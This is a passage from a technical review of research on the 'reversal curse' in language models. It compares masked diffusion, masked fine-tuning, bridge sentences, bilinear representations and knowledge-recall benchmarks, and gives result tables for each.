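Whether the masking rate is fixed or random matters for long names. A procedure that hides each token with a probability of 15% hides all of a four-token name only 0.05% of the time. Otherwise, part of the name stays visible and makes any hidden tokens easier to predict. If the rate is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the procedure hides the whole name 20% of the time, though often along with much of the surrounding text.

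The researchers compared these methods on pairs of invented entities and on biographies of 10,000 invented people:

| Training | Pairs, forward | Pairs, reverse | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% | 8% | not given |
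| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The methods used different network designs, but the researchers got consistent results when they repeated the experiments with one design. On the biographies, reverse accuracy with uniform-rate masking kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. The researchers suggest that training may rarely include the combination of hidden and visible tokens that the reverse question requires.

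Fixed-rate masking can work, as in BICO, which also hides 15% of the tokens. Starting from a pretrained model may have helped BICO, because the model could already produce names and sentences.

A model could also pass these tests by swapping the names in any statement, which would be wrong for a relation such as "likes". To check for this, the researchers used chains in which A points to B and B points to C, then asked for each of B's neighbours. A left-to-right model trained on copies with the entities in reverse order gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time when the copies were unmarked, but made no such errors when they were marked. Uniform-rate masking gave perfect accuracy without markers.

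### Masked diffusion

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used this kind of masking for a whole pretraining run. Their model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the procedure picks a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the loss is the average over texts and values of t of

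−(1/t) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. To answer a question, LLaDA starts with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens and fills them all in. It then hides the tokens it is least confident about and predicts them again, hiding fewer each time until none are left. The name "diffusion" comes from image generators that turn random noise into a picture in a similar series of steps.

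Nie and colleagues tested the model on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems, without fine-tuning it on them:

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| LLaDA-8B Instruct | 51.8% | 45.6% | 6.2 |

LLaDA scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o at recalling the previous line but 31 points lower at recalling the next one. Much of LLaDA's smaller gap between the two directions therefore comes from its weaker forward score. Still, GPT-4o lost more than half of its accuracy when recalling the previous line instead of the next, while LLaDA lost about an eighth. The three models trained on different text, so this is weaker evidence than the GLM experiment. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which introduces a better successor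 of the same size, acknowledges that LLaDA also trailed strong left-to-right models more generally.

### From a gap on the left to a gap on the right

Masking alone doesn't fully explain these results, because the model trains on "___ is B" and the reverse query is "B is ___". Jeon and colleagues worked out how learning could carry over from one to the other in a diffusion model with a single attention layer. The model's score for A at the gap is

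score(A) = Σ αₖ · Y[xₖ, A]

where the sum runs over the positions k in the text. Y is a table of scores like the one in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, and Y[B, A] is how strongly reading B supports the answer A. The weight αₖ is the share of attention that the gap gives to position k.

Most current models, including LLaDA, encode position with RoPE, which affects only the attention weights. It rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on position and leaves the vectors that carry content unchanged, so Y[B, A] is the same whichever side of the gap B is on. Training on "___ is B" raises Y[B, A] and lowers the entries in B's row for every other answer. The query "B is ___" uses the same row.

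Suppose Y[B, A] is 10, all other entries are 0, and the vocabulary has 100 tokens. If the gap gives B 80% of its attention when B is on the right, A's score is 8 and its probability is 97%. If the gap gives B 50% of its attention when B is on the left, A's score is 5 and its probability is 60%. The reverse answer's probability is lower than the forward one's but far above the 1% of a random guess.

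The transfer therefore depends on whether the gap still attends to B from the other side. Jeon and colleagues proved that, with RoPE, the attention scores for B on the two sides are positively correlated on average, with a correlation of at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes a particular statistical relationship between the vectors for the gap and for B, and the researchers call this assumption an idealisation. ALiBi, another position encoding, only adds a distance-dependent amount to the score, so the correlation is exactly 1.

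They tested this on strings that contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and filler tokens. In training, the lowercase letter always came first. The reverse test put the uppercase letter first and asked for the lowercase one:

| One-layer model | Reversal accuracy, 10 tokens | Reversal accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, next-token prediction | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion, separate learned vector for each position | 11.5% | 27.8% |
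| Diffusion, RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Diffusion, ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Forward accuracy was above 97% in every case. Transfer was weakest when a separate vector was added for each position, as the theory predicts, because this mixes position into the content that B contributes. Fine-tuning LLaDA on parent-child sentences in one order steadily raised the probability of the right name in the reverse query, though that probability stayed below the one in the forward query.

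In this theory, the two queries share an entry that leads from B to A, whether B comes before or after the gap. Recalling B from A uses a different row of the table, so the theory fits the weak lookup explanation. The theory also leaves out the relation, since Y[B, A] would support A regardless of how the sentence related B to A. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how a model learns which relations are inverses, or when it would reverse a fact wrongly.

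### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to left-to-right models without changing the network. The prompt contains a text with some tokens blanked out and an instruction to restore it, and the model learns to write out the complete text. The share of blanked tokens varies between 5% and 95%, so the same text produces many different training examples.

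The table gives reverse scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with LLaDA for comparison. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer, which is more lenient than an exact match. Except in the second row, the models trained on a single wording of each text.

| Training | Name from description | Description from name | Name from three biographical facts | Wikipedia articles |
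|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Next-token prediction with paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| Masked diffusion (LLaDA) | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

Masked fine-tuning did about as well as true diffusion, and three other left-to-right models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave similar results. Masked fine-tuning also recovered descriptions from names, which BICO could not do, although the lenient scoring may explain part of that difference. Entity-preserving reversal did much worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their text had 30 wordings of each fact.

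The most realistic test used Wikipedia articles about recent events, which the models knew little about before fine-tuning. Paraphrases that rearranged the information raised Llama's reverse score to 62.8%, so changing the order of the text helped. Masked fine-tuning on the original wording raised the score to 93.0%.

The masked copy puts B before the second mention of A, but a control by Pan and colleagues indicates that this order doesn't explain the benefit. When they left the copy unmasked, B still came before the second A, but the method failed completely, because the model could copy A from the prompt instead of recovering it from B. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies that repeated the full name in every sentence probably failed for the same reason. In another control, Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy with random tokens, and accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning,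 so the benefit doesn't come simply from putting varied text in front of each example.

The method requires about twice the computation per training step, because each example contains the text twice. Pan and colleagues write that faster learning makes up for this. But in the curves they fitted to the Wikipedia results, masked fine-tuning had the highest final accuracy and approached it the most slowly. They also report each model at the training step where it scored best on the test questions, which makes all the results somewhat better than they would be in practice.

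### Which name the model has to predict

These methods hide tokens at random, so they could work because masking helps in some general way, such as by making the model attend more to the whole sentence. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by hiding everything except the source.

They compared next-token prediction, masked fine-tuning as Pan and colleagues designed it, and masked language modelling (the method behind BERT), in which a network fills in a gap using the text on both sides. They trained models from scratch on the simplest dataset, the three-token facts from *Latent learning*. For the others, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the much larger Gemma-3 4B.

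| Dataset | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either masked method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With the same training text, both masked methods could reverse at least some of the facts stated in only one order, but next-token prediction got no help from the facts stated in both orders. Masked fine-tuning did much worse on ordinary language than in Pan and colleagues' tests, so it isn't a dependable fix in every setting. BERT scored higher, but its training method may not be the reason, because BERT and Gemma also differ in size, design and pretraining.

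The last column is the most informative. The models still had to predict hidden relation words and targets, so they got whatever general benefit masking provides. But they never had to predict A from B, and reversal accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets.

In this control for masked fine-tuning, A is still a prediction target because the model has to write out the whole sentence. But the model can copy A from the prompt, as in Pan and colleagues' test with nothing blanked out. The model therefore has to predict A when it can see B but not A; including A in the loss isn't enough.

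The researchers then varied which of the three tokens they hid in the simplest dataset. In masked fine-tuning, every version that sometimes hid the source had some success, while the others scored zero. In masked language modelling, hiding the source alone did not work reliably, and only hiding both the source and the target did. Jeon and colleagues raise the problem that a model may learn to fill a gap in one position but not in another, which may explain this result. In these experiments, training the model to predict the source was therefore necessary but not always enough.

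In a further test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on "A > B", where ">" stands for the relation, and hid A or the relation but never B. They then asked it to complete "A > ___". Its accuracy was 0%, even though the query followed the order of the training text and the model had seen B in every training example. The result may exaggerate the effect, because the model had never trained on these sentences with a gap at the end. Still, it is the opposite of what one would expect if text order explained the curse.

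These results support what can be called the prediction-target explanation. A model learns to produce A from B when training requires it to predict A with B visible and A hidden. In a left-to-right model, word order determines which names are visible. If a model can see both sides of a gap, or a masked copy of the text, training can require it to predict either name from the other without any change to the sentences. What the model must predict then matters more than word order.

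These results count against the strong text-order version, because the imbalance between orders can't be the whole cause if the same text produces 0% with one kind of training and 88% with another. The weak version could still be true, because it concerns models as companies now train them. The strong lookup version correctly predicts that hiding the source works and that hiding everything else fails.

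### Two entries or one shared fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models that had learned to reverse stored each fact once or in two entries. They recorded MLP neuron activity at the answer's position, once for the forward query and once for the reverse. If MLP layers work as key-value memories, this activity indicates which entries the input triggers.

They measured the cosine distance between these states, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and averaged it over 20 facts. A fact and its reverse were far apart in both kinds of masked model. In the masked language model, the reverse was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact. For this model, they could also compare the states for the same fact with and without a mask, as a baseline for how close two versions of one fact can get.

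The distance between the two states is suggestive, but they should differ somewhat even if both draw on a shared store, because one is about to produce B and the other A. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore looked for a consistent step from one state to the other, like the one between the word vectors for a capital and its country. Such a step can exist even when the states are far apart. If a model reversed facts by a general operation of this kind, the step from a fact to its reverse should be recognisable.

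For each test fact, the researchers subtracted the state for the reverse from the state for the original. They did the same with the states for other facts, which shared its source, its relation or nothing with it. They then tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary, could distinguish the true reversals from the other pairs. An accuracy of about 50% would be no better than chance.

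In the model given masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs that shared a source. The paper is inconsistent about which model groups facts by source more strongly, but the researchers did not find a distinct step for reversing a fact in either one. They conclude that both models behave as if they store the two directions separately.

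They also checked whether the models had learned only that A and B go together, like Jeon and colleagues' table, which cannot record the relation. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had learned only the pairing would complete "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp". The models never did this with the nonsense words or the three-token facts. They produced A from B only when the prompt gave the right relation, so they must have stored the relation too.

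The probe can detect only linear patterns, so Coda-Forno and colleagues say their results don't rule out a nonlinear connection between the two directions. A more direct test is to edit a fact in one direction and check whether the answer in the other direction changes. When Guo and colleagues edited forward facts in two diffusion models, the reverse answers barely changed.

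## Can the reverse be learned without training on it?

Reversed text and masked training both train the model to produce A from B, so their success doesn't show whether a method that doesn't do this could work. Under the strong version of the lookup explanation, none would. Nanda wrote in 2023 that no fix came to mind. Researchers have since tried adding sentences that don't link B to A, changing how the network represents an entity, and using stronger weight decay.

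### Sentences that say nothing new

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 100 invented couples, which they made by pairing real first names at random. The training text had three kinds of line for each couple, all in question-and-answer form:

| Line | Question | Answer | Copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
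| Bridge for Alice | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| Bridge for Bob | The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |
| Reverse query | The wife of Bob is? | Alice | None |

The two bridge lines, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", don't reveal who is married to whom. Someone who knew only that Alice had a husband could write the first one.

When the researchers trained the model on forward facts alone ("The husband of Alice is Bob"), it got about 0% of the reverse queries right. When they added the bridge lines, it got nearly 50% right. A model that had learned only to name one of the 100 wives would get about 1%. The results for parents and children were similar.

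Both versions started from the same pretrained model, whose training text probably named many real couples in both orders. The fine-tuning text never put a husband's name before his wife's. A difference in text order therefore can't explain the gain.

### How low-rank weights fill the blank

Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer transformer. The model reads an entity and a relation, gives each half of its attention, and adds up their scores for every possible answer. If we leave out the relation and the other couples, the scores for Alice and Bob form a small table:

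| Token read | Score for "Alice" | Score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f | l |
| Bob | g | m |

The forward fact requires l to be at least 1, on a scale that the theory fixes. The bridge lines, which the theory simplifies to "The name of Alice is Alice", require f and m to be at least 1. No training line constrains g, the reverse entry.

Many tables fit the training text, so the outcome depends on which one training favours. The model computes its scores with two matrices multiplied together, and training adjusts each separately. Under the theory's assumptions, gradient descent then favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A small nuclear norm tends to go with low rank, meaning that the rows are combinations of a few shared patterns. For a table of this size,

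nuclear norm = √(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

With forward facts only, f and m can be 0 and l is 1. The norm is then 1 + |g|, which is smallest when the reverse entry, g, stays at 0. With the bridge lines, f, l and m are all 1, and the norm is about 2.24 if g is 0 but only 2 if g is 1. The table with the smallest norm has 1 in every cell, so the rows for Alice and Bob are identical, and reading "Bob" now supports "Alice" as an answer.

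Two theorems prove the result for the full one-layer model. A model trained only on forward facts gives the correct source the same score as every other source. If the training data also includes the bridge lines, the model scores the correct source higher than every other entity. When the researchers trained such a model on ten pairs, its weights matched the predicted pattern and it reversed all ten.

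The calculation depends on two separate matrices. If training adjusted the table directly, it would favour the smallest sum of squares, f² + g² + l² + m², which is lowest when g is 0 whatever the other entries are. The one-layer model that Zhu and colleagues analysed merges the two matrices, so bridge lines should not help it.

In the small table, reading "Bob" supports "Alice" and "Bob" equally, so the answer has to depend on the relation. The theory assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". Forward training makes "husband" favour the men's names over the women's, so "wife" automatically does the opposite. The model's knowledge that the two relations are inverses therefore comes from this assumption. Ma and colleagues defend it as an idealised version of what models learn in pretraining, where relations often correspond to consistent directions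 between word vectors.

They also prove that the task is equivalent to another kind of inference if the vector for the identity relation ("name") lies halfway between those for "husband" and "wife". Huang and colleagues had found that models can infer this way, working out a person's language from their home city after learning both facts about other people. Here, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are like two people from the same city, because both have the name Bob. The model learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice and infers that Bob's wife is also Alice. The lines for Llama follow this pattern.

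### Wording, copying and name length

The wording was essential. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama on the plain bridge sentence from their theory, "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned the reverse. A likely reason is that a full transformer can copy "Alice" from the prompt, so training on these lines does little to change how the weights store her name. The one-layer model, by contrast, has fixed attention and must store the link from Alice to herself in the same matrix as the fact about her marriage.

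Copying also interferes with the version that works, because a model can answer "The wife of Alice's husband is?" by repeating the name that follows "wife of". One measure of this copying is how often the model named Bob as his own wife. It did so almost every time within a few training steps. The rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. With the plain bridge, it reached about 60%.

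Repeating the forward fact made the model better at reversal, and six copies worked best. Ma and colleagues conclude that the facts should provide most of the training signal, and the bridge lines should only influence how the model stores them.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names:

| Type of name | Example | Reversal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-token number | 34 | Nearly 100% |
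| Two-token name | Sophia | About 50% |
| Three-token name | Catalina | 10% |

Wang and Sun saw a similar decline when entities had two-token names instead of a single learned vector. This is a serious practical limit, since a full name like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" takes at least three tokens.

Reversal accuracy depended on weight decay. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. This partly fits the theory, because weight decay also favours a low nuclear norm when a model multiplies two matrices. The theory doesn't predict the fall at higher values, though strong weight decay can make any fact harder to learn.

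The experiment had other advantages over ordinary training. The researchers tried six learning rates and several weight decay values to find the best settings. They also kept each couple's lines in the same training batch, whereas related sentences in a pretraining corpus may be millions of documents apart.

### How much of the reverse do the lines contain?

The bridge line about Alice's husband's wife helps the model even though it states no new fact. It uses the inverse relation, "wife", and trains the model to predict Alice. It also refers to Bob without naming him, through the words "Alice's husband". The forward fact trains the model to recall Bob after those words. If the model forms some representation of Bob when it reads them in the bridge line, the line trains it to get from that representation, plus "wife", to Alice.

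A defender of the strong lookup version could therefore reasonably call this reverse training in which the model supplies B itself, but that changes the original claim, which was about training the model to produce A from B. Here, no training example has Bob's name in the prompt and Alice as the answer. The model still has to treat the name "Bob" like the phrase "Alice's husband", and the only encouragement to do so is the indirect link through "The name of Bob is Bob".

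The result also complicates the finding from masked training that the model must be trained to predict A while A is hidden from it. In the bridge line, Alice's name is in the prompt, so the model can copy it. This kind of copying completely prevented reversal in the masked experiments, but here the model sometimes learned reversal despite it. The different wording and the tuned weight decay may explain the difference, but no one has compared the two methods directly.

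The experiment can't show whether the model learned a general rule that would let it reverse a marriage without bridge lines, because every couple in the test had its own. Related work suggests it might not have. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) introduced the method for a different problem, in which a model learns "a leads to b" and "b leads to c" separately and must then get from a to c. In that work, accuracy closely followed the share of entities that had bridge lines.

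If the same holds for reversal, a developer would need bridge lines for every fact, much as they would need reversed copies. Bridge lines are also harder to write for relations that aren't one-to-one, which the theory doesn't cover. For example, "the child of Alice's father" may be Alice's brother. A simple next experiment would be to train a model with bridge lines for half the couples and test it on the other half.

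### One person, two representations

Lin and colleagues found that a small transformer did not learn by itself to connect Bob as an output with Bob as an input. They gave a GPT-2-type model the first step of a chain, a and a relation, so that it was about to output b. They then took the internal vector from that point and inserted it where the model would normally read b at the start of the second step. If the vector for producing b worked like the vector for reading it, the model would have gone on to output c. A model trained without bridge lines failed completely.

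*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that larger language models fail on such chains for the same reason. A representation shaped by training to produce a name may be unsuitable for looking up facts about it. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) gives a proof for a simplified version of the task. With identity lines, the model learns similar representations for a and b and can apply what it has learned about b to a. Without them, the two representations stay nearly at right angles and the chain fails.

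A chain requires the model to use b in one new role, as an input after learning it as an output. Reversal requires two such changes, because Bob, whom the model learned to produce, becomes the input, and Alice, whom it learned to read, becomes the output. Nanda argues, and Grosse and colleagues hypothesize, that this difference between reading and producing is the reason for separate entries. The bridge results suggest that training can reduce the difference.

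The bridge may not make a model reason through the middle entity. Lin and colleagues attribute its success to the same preference for low-rank weights, which they say creates a direct link, or "shortcut", from a to c. Accuracy was almost perfect when each starting entity had one possible first step, but it fell steadily as they raised that number to nine. Small models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma showed the same decline.

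Wang and Sun treat the reversal curse as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a mind recognises that separate pieces of information belong to one thing. Just as a person who sees a red ball and a blue cube has to connect each colour with the right shape, a language model has to connect Bob as the subject of one sentence with Bob as the object of another. Wang and Sun propose that transformers fail at this because they represent a concept inconsistently as subject and object, and because its representations are entangled with those of other concepts, that is, similar names interfere with each other.

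Their remedy uses a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model learns to predict a vector that represents the missing content, rather than the next token. If the model uses the same vector for Bob when it reads his name as when it predicts him, then training on a fact in which Bob comes last also shapes the representation it uses when he comes first.

Wang and Sun report that this design breaks the reversal curse without rearranging the training text or letting the model look ahead. Adding memory layers that help keep concepts separate further improved its generalization. This result is evidence against the strong version of the lookup explanation, because the model learned to answer in a direction in which the tested facts had not appeared during training.

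The JEPA result is weaker evidence about existing language models. The method changes what the network predicts and how it represents entities, so the result doesn't show that ordinary next-token training could produce the same representations. Wang and Sun describe learning to bind concepts with less human scaffolding as an open challenge.

### A relation between two names

Language models can sometimes learn facts in both directions through ordinary next-token training, without a new architecture or bridge lines. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that some transformers trained with high weight decay on invented families could infer the mother and father relations missing from their training text.

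The researchers compared models that scored above 98% on the missing relations with models that scored below 40%. They wanted to know how each kind represented a relation between two people. Let s be the model's internal vector at the end of the subject's name and o the vector at the end of the object's name. In a bilinear representation, each relation has a matrix M, and the score for a pair of people is

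score = sᵀ M o

The score is high if the relation holds and low if it doesn't. The same number can also be written with the two people swapped:

sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s

If M represents "husband", its transpose Mᵀ represents "wife". In the one-matrix account of lookup, the transpose also contains the reverse fact, but the network cannot use it when answering. A network that stored relations in bilinear form could use one matrix for both directions.

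The researchers looked for this structure by fitting three kinds of probe to each layer. They fitted the bilinear probe on 125 families and tested it on 125 others. Guessing from the family and relation alone would again be right about a third of the time.

| Probe | What it assumes about a relation | Result in models that could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Translational | Adding a fixed vector to the subject gives the object | Near or below one third on average |
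| Linear | A matrix and a fixed vector turn the subject into the model's answer | Near or below one third |
| Bilinear | A matrix between the subject and the object gives a score | Above 95% at its peak, in layers 6 to 9 of 12 |

In the models that could not reverse, all three probes did badly on average. The translational probe worked only for "husband" and "wife", and only in the models that could reverse.

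The matrices also behaved as the algebra predicts. In the successful models, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the transpose of the "sister" matrix identified brothers. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" identified fathers, since a father in these families is the mother's husband. These tests worked best in the same middle layers and failed in the models that could not infer the reverse.

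The probes have two weaknesses as evidence about reversal. They covered only families whose documents contained all eight relations, so they did not measure how the model represented families with missing facts. A bilinear probe also receives both names, so it can detect information about a pair that the network doesn't use in this form. The researchers suspect that certain attention heads do the calculation, because attention also compares pairs of vectors through a matrix, but they did not test this.

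### Edits that reach the reverse

Editing is a stronger test because it changes the network and then checks its answers. For each model, the researchers made 50 separate edits, each replacing a woman's husband with another member of her family. They fine-tuned the output weights of a single MLP layer on the new fact, and repeated this for each of the 12 layers. They then asked the model to name the new husband's wife, his children, and the children's father.

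Almost all the edits worked in the forward direction, whether or not the model could reverse. The related answers often changed too in models that could reverse, but almost never in the others. The models that could reverse also kept more of their unrelated facts intact.

These results differ sharply from those on the BAKE benchmark and from Guo and colleagues' edits to diffusion models, where reverse answers hardly changed after a forward edit. Guo and colleagues' proof that one key-value pair can't improve both directions may not apply here, because it assumes that an edit's effect is proportional to how strongly the question triggers it. An edit in an early layer changes the vectors that all later layers process, so its effect need not be proportional.

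The best layers for editing fit this interpretation. Edits carried over most often in layers 1 to 4, before the middle layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. The researchers suggest that an edit has to change the representation while the network is still forming it.

Edits carried over better in models with higher bilinear probe accuracy at their best layer, and a straight-line fit explained about 94% of the variation (R² = 0.939). But some models reversed almost perfectly while others failed, and two such clusters can produce a high R² even if the measures are unrelated within each cluster. The correlation also doesn't show that the bilinear structure causes edits to carry over, since weight decay could encourage both.

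The shared family names may have helped here too, since a question about Cody Scott Wall could also trigger an edit to Ebony Scott Wall's husband. The models that failed had the same overlap, so the overlap alone isn't enough to make an edit carry over.

All these models had about 206 million parameters and learned only family relations. The researchers present them as proof that transformers can form such a structure, but doubt that large language models store all their knowledge in one form. Models trained on ordinary text may rarely form this structure, which would fit the poor reverse scores on BAKE.

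Coda-Forno and colleagues searched for a shared store in models that learned reversal through masking. They found no consistent step from a fact's representation to that of its reverse, but their test may have missed a two-way structure. In the family models, a probe that assumed a fixed step missed most of the relations that a bilinear probe found. Fitting bilinear probes to the masked models, and editing their facts in one direction, would show whether they have such a structure.

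## Is the reverse fact missing from the model, or only hard to retrieve?

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have no entry leading from her name to his, or it may have one that the question fails to trigger. According to the lookup explanation, training on the fact in only one direction doesn't create that entry. Evidence that the entry exists but is hard to retrieve would therefore count against the explanation, and some researchers believe they have found such evidence in recent models from Google and OpenAI.

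### Encoding and recall in current models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers at Google and the Technion built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts on Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities, and the one that comes first in the article is the source. In the article on the band Love and Money, for example, the source is the band, and the other entity is Bobby Paterson, the bassist who formed it with three former members of the group Friends Again. The direct question follows this order and asks for the bassist, while the reverse question asks for the band.

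The benchmark measures two abilities. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in its original setting. The model is given the article's text up to Paterson's name and has to supply the name, either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question about it. A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four questions without that text, two direct and two reverse. The researchers asked each question eight times and required more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of the two encoding tasks.

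They ran 13 models with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer:

| Model | Facts encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

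The best models could reproduce nearly every fact in its original setting, but for at least a quarter of those facts they failed one or more of the four questions. Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on the reverse questions. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they didn't know.

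With thinking, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the reverse disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple choice with four options. Nine models did better on the reverse version than on the direct one, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that models have the association in both directions and only struggle to recall it in one. Two of them, Nitay Calderon and Gal Yona, called the reversal curse "a recall problem" in an August 2026 blog post about the paper.

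### The encoding test runs forward

Both encoding tasks give the model the text before the target and ask for the target. A model that passes has an entry from the band Love and Money to Bobby Paterson, but the tasks don't test whether it has one from Paterson to the band. The researchers left out a reverse version because the preceding text often contains the answer, frequently as the page title. So when a model encodes a fact but fails the reverse question, the benchmark shows that it stores the forward fact and doesn't produce the reverse answer. The lookup explanation also predicts this result.

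GPT-5 scores 74% on reverse questions, while models fine-tuned on facts in one direction score near zero when asked the reverse. GPT-5 probably does better because other pages in its training text state many of these facts the other way round. Some reverse questions also contain clues to the answer. For example, several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question asking for one of them has to mention its director, Paola Cortellesi, to have a single answer. A model could then identify the film from its director without using the link from the festival. The reverse scores therefore probably overstate how well these models reverse a fact.

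### Why multiple choice needs no reverse entry

A model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question by looking up each option in the forward direction. For the question about Paterson, it could recall the bassists of Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, then choose the band whose bassist was Paterson. Even a model that stores no reverse facts could therefore do equally well in both directions.

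Results from one-way fine-tuning suggest that listing possible answers in the question helps models give the right one. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, six fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters chose the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored near zero when the question didn't list the names. The models and scoring methods differ, but the gap is consistent with models using each listed name to start a forward lookup.

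Forward lookup doesn't explain all the results in that study, however. The researchers trained the models on two groups of facts about invented people, one with the name first and one with the description first. They drew all four options from the same group. These are the results for Llama-2-13B-chat, where the open-question score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response:

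| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after writing down a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 95.6% | 66.8% | 96.0% |
| Name first | Description | 2.2% | 70.3% | 48.9% |
| Description first | Name | 5.7% | 25.5% | 24.6% |
| Description first | Description | 91.0% | 27.8% | 44.0% |

The strangest result is in the last row, where the model, like the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, could name the person from a description but did little better than guessing when the question listed the names as options. If it could start a forward lookup from anything in the prompt, it would have gone from the description to the name and picked it.

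These results also count against the idea that recognising an answer reveals a two-way association. The description-first and name-first facts paired names with descriptions equally often. If the model had stored the facts without direction, or simply remembered which names and descriptions appeared together, multiple choice would have worked for both groups. It worked only when the training text put the name first.

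### Recall that starts from names

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* proposes that models have a "thinking bias", meaning that when asked about a person, they start recalling facts from the names in the question. This works for name-first facts, which are stored starting from the name, but not for description-first facts, which are stored starting from the description.

To see where recall began, the researchers asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models usually began that fact with a person's name, and did so 70% to 89% of the time even when the question gave a description and the training text had put the description first. In one example, the training text named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of the world's first underwater symphony. When asked who composed it, Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the other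 options, and chose him. Before fine-tuning, the models also began with a name more than 90% of the time when asked about real celebrities.

The last column of the table partly fits this account. When the question contained a single name and the training text put names first, writing down a fact raised accuracy to 96.0%. When the question listed four names, writing down a fact lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 48.9%. A model that writes down only one fact may choose a name before comparing all four. For description-first facts, accuracy rose to 44.0% when the question gave the description, perhaps because the model sometimes did begin with the description.

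Attention patterns support the same conclusion. The researchers multiplied each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. Names contributed more than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

The bias was hard to remove. Accuracy on description-first facts stayed near chance after 20 passes through the training text instead of three. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with those people. With blank infilling, two Llama-2 models answered about 90% of open reverse questions about name-first facts, but their multiple-choice accuracy on description-first facts was still between 24.5% and 33.2%. The same pattern appeared with invented book titles and plots.

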